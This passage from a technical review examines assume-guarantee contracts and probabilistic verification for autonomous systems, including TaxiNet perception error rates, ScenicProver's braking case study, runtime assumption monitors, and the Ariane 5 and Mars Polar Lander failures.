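The rates come from 11,108 pictures with known positions. For example, 7,035 of them show an aircraft heading straight. The network classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right. So whenever the aircraft in the model is heading straight, the estimate is "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. The size of the table depends only on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network, and PRISM answers a query covering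 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

This model can also be used to test whether an extra safeguard is worthwhile. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules that use activity inside the network to predict when it is likely to be wrong. If a picture fails this check, the system takes another, and it aborts after too many failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the pictures passed. Among those, 76 per cent of headings were correct, up from 70 per cent without the check, and the probability of an error by the aircraft fell.

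The result depends on how accurate the rates are. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they assume that the pictures are a representative sample and that conditions don't change over time. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of pictures, but could do so for only four steps within a two-hour limit. They also left out mistakes that never occurred in the sample. For example, none of the 2,101 pictures of an aircraft heading left produced the estimate "right", but by a standard rule of thumb the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent.

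The model also assumes that each estimate is independent of the last. When the aircraft is heading right, the network misjudges the heading 48 per cent of the time, so three misjudgements in a row have a probability of about 11 per cent in the model. On a real taxiway, successive pictures look almost alike, so if glare causes the first mistake, it will probably cause the next two as well. The aircraft leaves the taxiway when the network makes the same mistake several times in a row.

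### Bright and dark pictures

Two years later, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a single table of rates can average over large differences between conditions. They divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright pictures and 54 per cent of the dark ones.

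They then calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

| Light | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One pooled table for all pictures | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the right value in the dark. The obvious first step is to keep the aircraft parked when the light is poor, but an engineer with only the pooled table might try to improve the network in general instead.

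Watson and colleagues also give a bound for light that changes in an unknown order. If every stretch of 20 steps has an error probability of at most ε, and leaves the surviving aircraft in a condition where the same bound applies again, the error probability over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They could prove that these conditions hold for any mixture of bright and dark with ε = 0.306, which gives an upper bound of 84 per cent after five stretches. They advise readers to treat the high figures with caution because the models are coarse.

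One objection to contracts for perception is that they can't measure how safe a system is when a component fails to meet them. This applies to the second premise for TaxiNet, which is either true or false. The 2023 monitor partly addresses the objection, since Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates to calculate how often the monitor would have to step in.

### Do the rates hold somewhere else?

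Someone who measures error rates at one airport will want to use them at another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to test whether the rates still apply. They first replace each rate with an interval wide enough to contain the true rate with a chosen confidence, and use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success for any rates within the intervals. They then collect labelled data in the new surroundings, calculate which rates are plausible there, and measure how much of that range lies inside the old intervals. This gives a minimum probability of success if the model is valid, and a measure of confidence that it is valid.

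Peper and colleagues did not test the method on the aircraft. In one of their two trials, a simulated vehicle drove to a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. Confidence that the model was still valid ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 in four sets of data from unchanged surroundings. It was zero in ten sets with a large added bias, where the vehicle reached the waypoint in 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs. The two groups separate cleanly partly because the trial left out smaller biases, which the researchers could not clearly label as inside or outside the model, although an engineer would most need the test in those cases.

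Peper and colleagues calculate a confidence for each small region of the vehicle's surroundings, and the single figure they report is the median, because regions with little data would otherwise dominate. Half the regions may have a lower confidence than the median, and a vehicle can fail in any of them. Their definition of a valid model seems to require the rates in all regions to fit at once. If each of the 576 regions in this trial fitted with an independent confidence of 99 per cent, the chance that all of them did would be 0.3 per cent. The new data also have to include true positions, which someone has to measure by other means before the system goes into service.

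### Taxiing as a test case today

The 2023 algorithm can derive a precise requirement for a network from the system around it. Much of the later work on vision has used probabilities or images from a learned model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a second network generates the pictures for the taxiing controller. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the state of the aircraft and two for variation in the picture, so it is small enough to analyse. A proof about it covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, and somebody still has to show that a real camera produces nothing worse.

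Other researchers use shields, which restrict the controller's actions when perception is uncertain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies one to a simulated version of the taxiing task with 15 possible states, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) continues work on such shields.

Taxiing is no longer the hardest test. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses it only to compare a learned model's images with held-out ones. The paper applies its verification procedure only to a car that must brake for an obstacle, which it calls the benchmark "that remains open".

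## Emergency braking, where contracts hold with a probability

The contracts in the earlier cases had to hold in every run, but nobody can guarantee that for a camera, a radar or a set of brakes. Dennis and colleagues expected this difficulty, and thought that guarantees of correct sensor data were unlikely but that a sensor would probably come with a reliability figure. They therefore hoped to prove, for example, that if sensor data are correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes that it is in a bad state.

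### Ninety-eight per cent of what?

The numbers were only an illustration, but the 97 per cent doesn't follow from the others. Suppose each percentage is a share of missions, so that the sensors go wrong in 2 per cent of missions and an action fails in 2 per cent. In the worst case these are different missions, so something goes wrong in 4 per cent of all missions and the theorem guarantees only 96 per cent. If the failures are independent, the figure rises only to 96.04 per cent (0.98 × 0.98). To reach 97 per cent, one would have to know more, for example that the agent copes with some of the failures.

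In general, if one contract holds in at least a share p₁ of runs and another in at least p₂, both hold in at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This rule, known as the union bound, applies however the failures are related, but the guarantee weakens as components are added. If each contract holds in 99 per cent of runs, ten components are guaranteed to meet their contracts together in at least 90 per cent of runs, but for a hundred components the bound falls to zero.

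A bigger problem is the phrase "of the time", which could also refer to single sensor readings. Here are three sensors that take 100 readings per mission, and each is right on 98 per cent of its readings:

| How the errors occur | Missions with no wrong reading |
|---|---|
| Each reading is wrong with probability 0.02, independently | 13% |
| The sensor is broken for the whole of 2% of missions | 98% |
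| Exactly two readings are wrong in every mission | 0% |

The assumption must therefore specify the unit the probability applies to. If the unit is a reading, the assumption must also specify how the errors cluster.

Engineers distinguish reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a whole period, from availability, the share of the time that it works. *Probabilistic Contracts* presents contracts that can express both. In an example from Hampus and Nyberg's *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05, a limit of about five in a million per hour if the risk is constant.

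The theory is older than these examples. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, Delahaye and Caillaud (2008) let each input of a component either follow a probability distribution or, like the percepts in AJPF, take any value. They showed that one can still combine the components' contracts into a contract for the whole system. Hampus and Nyberg argue that a contract theory needs probabilities to be useful in practice, because hardware failures, communication delays, machine learning and human behaviour all introduce chance.

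### Scoring a contract over random runs

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects the evidence as well as combining it. The tool is built on Scenic, a programming language for random scenarios. A Scenic program might specify a car on a road behind another car, with the weather and the other car's width drawn at random. The tool draws one such scene, and a simulator plays it out step by step. The resulting run records the surroundings and the values in every component at each step.

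An engineer describes a component by its interface: what it receives from and sends to other components, what it senses and what actions it takes. The inside can be readable code or a black box such as a neural network, as long as the simulator can run it. Components can contain other components, so the whole car is a component too.

A run satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G if A ⇒ G is true of that run. The contract's score is the probability that a random run satisfies it. Nobody can try every run, so ScenicProver computes a lower bound for the score and a confidence level. A confidence of 99.9 per cent means that, if many teams repeated the same tests, at most one in a thousand would get a bound above the true score.

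The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

- **Tests.** It simulates random runs, counts those that satisfy the contract, and calculates the bound with a standard formula for proportions. For example, 3,374 successes in 3,594 runs is 93.88 per cent, and the bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is 92.55 per cent.
- **Proofs.** The engineer writes a proof that every possible run satisfies the contract, and a program called Lean 4 checks it. The score is then 1. This works only for components whose code stays within a small part of the language, mostly arithmetic.
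- **Imported assumptions.** The engineer enters a probability and a confidence from elsewhere, and the tool accepts them.

ScenicProver combines the contracts of two components by applying the union bound to their scores and multiplying their confidences, so two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give one at 99.8 per cent. Multiplying the confidences requires the two pieces of evidence to be statistically independent, but this matters little here because the union bound, which doesn't require independence, also gives 99.8 per cent. Neither calculation accounts for a fault in a simulator that both tests rely on, which can make both results wrong together.

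Pacti, the contract tool that Narter and colleagues extended, computes many of the combined contracts automatically. The engineer proves the remaining steps in Lean. ScenicProver then produces an assurance case, a structured argument that traces the result for the whole system back to each test, proof and assumption.

### Three sensors and a median

The case study is a simplified emergency braking system. Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires that a car never get closer than a certain distance to the car in front, in a certain percentage of cases and with a certain confidence. These are the main contracts:

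| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The estimated distance to the car ahead is always within 0.1 m of the truth | Tests, with or without the sensor makers' guarantees |
| Speedometer | The reading is always exact | Assumed |
| Controller | If the estimate is at or below a danger threshold, the car brakes fully | Lean proof |
| Brakes | Full braking always cuts the speed by 0.9 m/s per time step, or stops the car | Assumed to hold in 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence |
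| Whole car | It always stays more than 5 m from the car ahead | Deduced from the others, with a Lean proof |

(The printed contracts omit the units. These are the ones that Scenic normally uses.)

The perception system has three sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. A fourth component outputs the median of the three measured distances. If two of the three are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median must be too. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres and the sensors report 20.05, 19.95 and 50. The median is 20.05, which is within 0.1 metres of the true distance despite the bad reading.

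In clear weather behind a wide car, the two guarantees therefore establish the perception contract without any tests. Vin and colleagues handle this with a new operation that they call a weak merge. If A₁ stands for these favourable conditions, p₁ for the contract's score when A₁ holds and p₂ for its score when A₁ does not, the merged score is:

p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁))

Here p₁ is proved to be 1, and about 35 per cent of the scenes have the favourable conditions. The weather and the car's width are fixed at the start, so the tool can identify these scenes and count them as successes without simulating them. All eight hours of simulation then go to the other 65 per cent.

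| After eight hours | Tests in all conditions | Tests plus sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs that count towards the score | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Failures among them | 220 | 197 |
| Runs credited without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row is one percentage point below the row above it because the brakes may fail in 1 per cent of runs. That assumption also limits the result to 99 per cent, however much testing is done. With the sensor guarantees, the bound reached 93.27 per cent after 15 minutes, higher than the other method's bound after eight hours.

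The braking study avoids the objection in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems* about components that break their contracts. Perception broke its contract in about one run in 20, and the calculation still produced a figure for the whole car. That figure is modest, though, because it allows the car to get too close in about one run in 18, compared with one in 12 without the sensor guarantees.

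### Did the method beat whole-system testing?

In Vin and colleagues' printed assurance cases, both methods tested the *perception* contract and then used the same proofs and assumptions to reach the conclusion about the car. Neither counted how often the car came within five metres of the one ahead. The cases therefore don't support the paper's description of the weaker result as what one gets from testing the system as a monolith.

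That count would probably have been much lower than the number of perception failures. If the sensors are 20 centimetres out when the other car is 50 metres away, the run breaks the perception contract but nobody is in danger. If none of the 3,594 runs had ended with the cars too close, a direct test would have given a bound of about 99.8 per cent, well above 94.59 per cent. So the braking study shows that sensor guarantees can save testing time once an engineer has divided the system, but not that dividing the system gives a better bound than testing it whole.

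A second study makes the fairer comparison. An inspection drone must stay more than one metre from a wall and from the floor, while making progress towards both. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and, separately, from camera images combined with motion sensors. Both estimates are assumed to be accurate to 0.3 metres, the satellite estimate when reception is good and the camera estimate when the wind is no more than 6 metres per second. The drone uses whichever estimate puts the obstacle nearer.

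Here the direct test did check the drone's distance from the wall and floor. In eight hours it completed 1,752 runs without a failure, which gives a bound of 99.61 per cent. The divided analysis simulated 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and counted another 1,980 as successes by proof, for a bound of 99.81 per cent. This roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent. The whole improvement comes from the runs counted by proof, so it depends on the assumptions about the sensors and motors behind them.

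### When a failed assumption counts as a success

The formula A ⇒ G is true whenever A is false, so a run in which the assumption fails satisfies the contract whatever the machine does.

In an invented example, a contract guarantees that the car stops within 20 metres if the road is dry. An engineer simulates 1,000 runs, 900 of them on wet roads. The car stops within 20 metres in only 50 of the 100 dry runs. Every wet run satisfies the contract because the road isn't dry, so the contract's score is (900 + 50) / 1,000, or 95 per cent, even though the car fails in half the runs where the contract applies. If the road were wet in every run, the score would be 100 per cent.

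ScenicProver partly protects against this. The weak merge measures the score for unfavourable conditions only on runs with those conditions, so clear days can't inflate it. Clear days count as successes in the merged result only because a separate proof covers them. The test log also lists runs with a failed assumption separately from those with a broken guarantee. No assumptions failed in the braking tests, but that is expected in the tests over all conditions because the perception contract there had no assumption.

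The log also records 559 rejected runs in the tests across all conditions. Scenic normally rejects a run that breaks a requirement written into the scenario. The score excludes these runs, which avoids the trap of counting them as successes but limits the result to runs that meet the requirements.

A run also satisfies the contract for the whole car if it breaks any of the contract's assumptions. The contract assumes that the car starts at rest, more than a set distance from the car ahead, and stays in a lane. It also assumes that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second, about 19 kilometres an hour, and that neither brakes harder than 0.9 metres per second per time step. If the car ahead hits a wall and stops dead, it breaks the last assumption, so the run satisfies the contract even if the car behind then crashes into it.

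What the 94.59 per cent establishes is that in at most 5.41 per cent of all runs, the assumptions hold and the car still gets too close. Vin and colleagues don't report how often the assumptions hold. The answer makes a large difference:

| Runs in which all the assumptions hold | Share of those runs in which the car surely keeps its distance | Share of all runs in which it surely does |
|---|---|---|
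| 100% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 4.6% |

The scenario file is called `highway.scenic`. On an ordinary highway, nearly every run would exceed the assumed speed limit of 19 kilometres an hour, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing. An engineer could easily count how often the assumptions hold in the same simulations, and should report that number next to the score.

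### What the bound depends on

The bound also depends on the mix of scenes. If it rained or snowed in every scene and perception did as well as it did in the tested 65 per cent, the bound for the same car would be 92.34 per cent. If every scene had clear weather and a wide car ahead, it would be 99 per cent. The printed assurance case identifies the mix only by the scenario file's name and version code, so a reader has to open the file to find out how often it rains or how long a run lasts. The length matters because the bound is per run, and a ten-minute run gives the sensors far more chances to fail than a ten-second one. These assumptions are as opaque as any in a hybrid automaton, although the tool lists the others very clearly.

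Imported figures need the same care about units. The brakes' 99 per cent is the share of runs in which *every* full braking command works. If a supplier instead found that 99 per cent of single commands work, and a run contains 20 commands, all 20 work in only about 82 per cent of runs (if failures are independent). The union bound also requires both figures to describe the same mix of runs, so testing the brakes only on a dry track would not be enough for a scenario that includes snow.

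The analysis treats the sensor guarantees as certain, but the published counts suggest that they were false in the simulator. This is an inference from the numbers, which Vin and colleagues don't discuss. Outside the favourable conditions, perception met its contract in 94.59 per cent of the simulated runs (by coincidence, the same figure as the final bound). If it never failed in favourable conditions, the rate over all conditions should be 96.4 per cent. The measured rate was 93.88 per cent, and the difference is about five times what chance would normally produce. A failure rate of roughly 7 per cent in the runs that the guarantees cover would account for it.

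The simulated radar may explain the gap, since its chance of failure rises as the car ahead gets narrower and may not be zero at 1.8 metres. Some other difference between the two sets of tests might also be responsible. A few hundred simulations in clear weather behind wide cars would probably show which explanation is right, but the method skips those runs to save time.

Each simulated sensor takes the true distance from the simulator and adds an error, which for the camera is a small amount of random noise. The study therefore includes no neural network, although the framework can accept one. The error rates for the taxiing aircraft, by contrast, were measured on a neural network. Vin and colleagues state that their test results hold for the simulated system, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

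They also hope that after a change to one component, engineers will have to retest only that component. This is true of the proofs; the Lean proof about the median, for example, holds whatever the controller does. The test scores carry over less well, because the controller affects which situations the sensors encounter. If a new controller followed other cars more closely, the old perception score might not apply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists renewing assurance after an update among the problems that need better theory, along with assume-guarantee reasoning about perception that is correct only with some probability.

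## How assumptions are checked, and what follows when one is false

Every combined result holds only if its assumptions do, so its value depends on who establishes them, and how. There are five main ways:

| Means | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about another component | One component's output is at most 5, and the next accepts anything up to 10 | The other component's own assumptions |
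| Engineering analysis | A calculation of the longest stopping distance from the brakes' rating and the car's weight | Conditions that the calculation leaves out |
| Testing | The inspection rover's 47 simulated journeys | Cases outside the sample |
| Runtime monitoring | The check on each estimate from the taxiing aircraft's network | What the machine does after an alarm |
| Plain acceptance | The exact speedometer in the braking study | Whether the assumption is true at all |

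A proof about another component can support an assumption, but that proof has assumptions of its own, which also need checking. Eventually the assumptions are about brakes, weather or people, and someone has to analyse, test, monitor or accept them.

### Finding out what to assume

Engineers have to identify an assumption before they can discharge it. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, studied the attitude controller of ESAIL, a small satellite that serves shipping. The controller turns the satellite to point the right way, and should command almost no torque about one axis when the satellite already does. The controller breaks this requirement for some inputs, but it may still meet it inside the satellite, where the other components limit the inputs it receives.

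The tool EPIcuRus runs tests and sorts them into passes and failures. It then uses genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate formulas, to find a condition on the inputs that separates the two groups. A model checker then tests whether this condition, used as an assumption, guarantees the requirement. EPIcuRus found a provably sufficient assumption for 31 of 32 combinations of requirement and input pattern, compared with 26 for an earlier version that used decision trees.

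The ESAIL engineers had worked out an assumption by hand. It requires the sum of ten terms, built from the satellite's motion and the momentum of its reaction wheels, to stay between −1 and 1 for a second. The formula is fully explicit, but few people could judge it by reading it. Gaaloul and colleagues got close to it with the tool EPIcuRus only when they did not require a proof that the assumption was sufficient. When they required one, the tool took about six hours and produced a simpler assumption. So engineers may have to choose between an assumption that describes the real limits well and one that a tool can prove sufficient.

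### What 104 papers assume

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys the assumptions that researchers make about cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls a physical process. It defines an assumption as a condition that must hold for a property proved about a model to carry over to the real machine in its real surroundings.

They chose 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance while a system runs. From each paper they extracted the guarantees, the assumptions behind them and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. This gave 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They developed 14 tags for the assumptions, revising them until new examples fitted, and sorted the tags into four categories. One assumption can have several tags, so the shares below are of the 637 tags assigned.

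| Category | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The mathematical model has a certain structure and matches the machine |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, people, faults and outside tools stay within stated limits |
| Physical | 18.7% | The machine starts in a given region, and its actuators and timing are adequate |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensors and perception are accurate enough |

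The small share of perception assumptions is the most worrying result, because perception errors are a known cause of unsafe behaviour. Yet these assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees about performance or feasibility. Papers that used neural networks seldom stated what they required of the network, and usually treated it as another part of the model. Many safety guarantees also held only for particular starting states.

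Li and colleagues tried to write each assumption as a formula and recorded what the formula needed. Most needed only algebra and basic logic. Temporal logics, the source of □ and ◇, made up 3 per cent of the features they counted, and probability and statistics about 14 per cent. They found that papers often replace a probability with a fixed bound, which hides how much risk remains. They recommend a form with two numbers:

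Pr(data)[ Pr(runs)[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the acceptable risk of failure in operation, and δ is the risk that the collected data were misleading. The emergency-braking result already has this form, with α at 5.41 per cent and δ at 0.2 per cent. Li and colleagues also ask researchers to describe the starting states, specify limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and report how the guarantee changes as those limits loosen.

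The survey has limits, most of which Li and colleagues list. They coded the papers by hand and had a second person check only 10 to 20 per cent. The broad tag for abstraction, which accounts for 35.5 per cent of the total, may include some assumptions about sensing. Page limits may explain some of the gaps. The survey also relies on quotations, so it can't count an assumption that doesn't appear in a paper's text, such as the order of steps that protected merging cars in the highway proof. It doesn't report how many of the 423 assumptions anyone had discharged.

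### Building a monitor for an assumption

Some assumptions can't be checked before a machine goes into service, because nobody knows exactly where it will operate. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) therefore recommend choosing assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs and that any human operator can understand. They accept that such an assumption may be stronger than necessary, since the weakest possible assumption, which the taxiing study computed, is not always the most useful.

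In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) build monitors that check a contract's assumptions, whereas the nuclear rover's monitors checked guarantees. They aim to strengthen "if A, then G" so that the component delivers G if A holds and raises an alarm if A fails.

Their example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a stream of satellite-navigation points. The contract assumes that each point is on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude and a longitude. It also assumes that the latitude is between −90 and 90, the longitude is between −180 and 180, and the times never decrease. The monitor comes from the program's own code:

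1. Find every place where the program reads input, and record the type of value it expects. This gives a small automaton that reads a whole number and then two decimals, over and over.
2. Add the limits on the values and the rule about time. People do this by hand, because the code doesn't contain all of these conditions.
3. Add the effects of the input library, such as skipping line breaks, and check that the monitor accepts every input the contract allows.

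The third step is necessary because the monitor receives only what the library passes on, so correct input might otherwise set off the alarm. This check rules out false alarms, but it does not establish that every violation raises an alarm, which is also part of the guarantee.

Sokolsky and colleagues show the difference with two versions of the program. The first reads one number at a time, and the second reads a whole line and takes the first three numbers from it. Suppose someone fits a new sensor that adds the altitude to each point, and the input begins:

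```
100  48.1  11.5  520
101  48.2  11.6  521
```

The first version takes 520 as the next time and 101 as the next latitude. No latitude can exceed 90, so the monitor raises an alarm. The second version ignores the extra number and gives the right answer.

If the altitude is absent but the line breaks disappear, the first version is unaffected because it never used line breaks. The second version treats the whole journey as one line, reads the first point and ignores the rest. Every value it reads is within the limits, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the distance is wrong. The same monitor, after passing the same check, therefore misses a violation that is harmful in only one of the programs. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding the number of points to the end of the input, which would expose the loss. They leave a general account of what such monitors miss to future work.

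### An alarm in time to stop

A monitor for a moving machine also has to give its warning early enough. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, using a simulated delivery robot that assumes no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 metres per second. They used Uppaal to verify that, under this assumption, the robot is never moving when a collision happens. The robot starts to brake when an obstacle is closer than the robot's braking distance plus the distance the obstacle can cover in that time, plus a buffer.

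While the robot runs, a monitor compares the obstacle's speed with the assumed limit. If an obstacle inside a "reaction area" exceeds that limit, the robot brakes at once. When the area was large enough, this prevented some of the collisions that the original proof did not rule out. Collisions still happened when the area was too small or the obstacle too fast.

A reaction area of fixed size protects the robot only from obstacles up to some speed. If the robot needs three seconds to stop, an obstacle moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time, and one moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres. The robot therefore has to start braking for the faster obstacle when it is 0.9 metres farther away. The monitor replaces the assumption "no obstacle exceeds 0.2 metres per second" with a weaker one, "no obstacle is too fast for the reaction area". This is an improvement,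 but an engineer still has to discharge the new assumption.

### Recovering after a violation

Stopping is safe for many robots, but it leaves the task unfinished. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a method that lets a robot revise its assumptions and continue. A program computes the robot's plan from a list of skills, such as "pick up the cup from table 2", and a GR(1) specification, the restricted form of contract that Narter and colleagues also use.

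The robot recovers in three stages:

- Detection: a monitor compares the situation before and after each change with the assumptions. One of them is that if the stone is on a table now, it will be on the same table at the next moment.
- Relaxation: if the change breaks an assumption A, the program replaces A with "A, or exactly the change just observed", and tries to compute a new plan.
- Repair: if no plan exists under the weaker assumption, the program searches for new skills that would make one possible, and a motion planner works out the movements.

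Meng and Kress-Gazit tried this on a real robot that carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. They broke its assumptions three times in one run.

| Violation | New skill | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A stone appears where the robot meant to put a block | Put the block on another table | 16 s |
| The cup becomes empty halfway to the assembly table | Turn back towards the loading table | 10.7 s |
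| A cone blocks the only known route | Drive around it, in both directions | 95 s |

The robot completed its task each time. After each repair it again had a plan that was correct under its current assumptions, so the method restores a guarantee. But the relaxed assumption is very narrow. As printed, the formula permits the stone's move only when everything else is as it was when the stone first moved that way, so the same move with the cup elsewhere would count as a new violation.

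The demonstration also relied on accurate information. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a person at a keyboard told the robot whether the cup was empty. The robot could also safely wait a minute and a half for a new plan, which a car on a motorway can't do.

Meng and Kress-Gazit name two kinds of failure that their method can't repair. One is a faulty low-level controller, because a new plan doesn't help if the robot can't carry it out. The other is a violated assumption that has already made the robot break a rule. For example, if the robot must not share a region with an obstacle and one enters the aisle it is in, no new skill can prevent the violation. The method also covers only assumptions about what must always hold, because a monitor can't detect that something assumed to happen eventually never will.

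### Ariane 5 flight 501

A false assumption in reused software caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, explained the cause in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 measured its position and movement with two identical inertial reference units, one active and one in reserve. Their software came largely from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This had allowed Ariane 4 to restart a countdown quickly after a late interruption, but the routine had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

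The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as quickly as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The error shut down the reserve unit and, a fraction of a second later, the active one. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned sharply and broke up.

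The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, to limit the load on the processor and because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin ruled out an overflow. They were right for Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 partners agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The assumption had been justified by engineering analysis for Ariane 4 and was then accepted for Ariane 5 without new analysis.

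The unit in effect had a monitor, because it detected the overflow, but it responded by shutting down, which caused the disaster. The designers expected random hardware faults, and shutting down a faulty unit makes sense when a healthy one can take over. Here both units ran the same software on the same flight, so both failed.

Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997) that a written contract would probably have prevented the loss. The limit on the variable appeared in project documents but not in the code that depended on it, so they proposed stating it as a precondition of the conversion routine. Anyone who reused the routine would then have known what to check, and a test that broke the precondition would have exposed the fault.

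Ken Garlington argued in a detailed critique of the article that the circumstances don't support this. The engineers believed the overflow was impossible, so they might not have written the precondition. If they had, reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, which wasn't in the specification, to see that it was false. Tests without that trajectory would not have violated the precondition either. Checking it in flight would have used scarce processing time and, without a better response to the error, led to the same shutdown.

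Garlington has the stronger argument about this flight. A precondition has to be compared with the conditions of use, and the project had left those out. The board's recommendations still support part of Jézéquel and Meyer's case, because they include identifying all the implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values it receives and checking them against how the equipment is used. The missing term in the cruise control formula also went undetected because no comparison was made.

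### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson's more fundamental objection, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), is that safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who operate and manage it, and you can't establish it by examining the parts. Accidents often happen when every component does what its specification requires but the combination is dangerous. Making the components more reliable doesn't prevent these accidents, because no component has failed.

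One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its landing legs produced brief false signals, normal for that design, when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as evidence of touchdown, as specified, and switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air.

A contract can describe this accident well. The software assumed that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, and the legs did not guarantee that. A compatibility check like the one in KeYmaera X would have rejected the connection, but only if someone had first written down the assumption and described the false signals accurately. Leveson argues that people fail to foresee exactly this kind of interaction. A rule for combining contracts can't supply an interaction that nobody thought of.

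John Rushby had considered a related problem in *Modular Certification* (2002). Authorities certify an aircraft as a whole, so a software component can't have its own certificate that carries over from one aircraft to another. Rushby proposed using assume-guarantee reasoning to change this, but he argued that ordinary contracts are not enough, because they describe what happens when everything works, and certifiers mainly want to know what happens when something fails. He therefore added two requirements.

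The first is partitioning, which means the computer system must prevent a faulty component from affecting others except through their declared interface. For example, a runaway program must not be able to overwrite another's memory or use up its processor time. The second is that each contract must have separate assumptions and guarantees for normal and abnormal conditions. The certifier must then check that each component's function is safe, that it delivers its guarantees when its assumptions hold, and that its failures stay controlled so that they don't spread from one component to the next.

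These requirements would have been useful for Ariane 5. A guarantee for abnormal conditions might have been that a failed unit never sends anything the main computer could mistake for flight data. A matching requirement for the main computer would have forced someone to decide how the rocket should fly after losing both units. Partitioning would not have helped, because the two units never interfered with each other and both failed from the same false assumption.

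With Rushby's method, analysing components can therefore deal with interactions, if people have described the interfaces those interactions pass through and the contracts cover failure as well as success. This answers only part of Leveson's objection, because someone still has to look at the whole system to decide which outcomes are hazardous and which contracts would prevent them. Software partitions don't stop heat, vibration or debris. Operators and managers don't have contracts in this sense either, and the project's partners decided to remove the trajectory from Ariane 5's specification.

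### When the decision-maker is a foundation model

A GWENDOLEN agent has plans that a person can read and a list of percepts that a checker can work through. Foundation models, large neural networks trained on very broad data, have neither. They include language models and models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. They have no stored beliefs for AJPF to read, and too many possible inputs for a checker to try them all. Seshia and colleagues had already warned that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, and that an over-approximation would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

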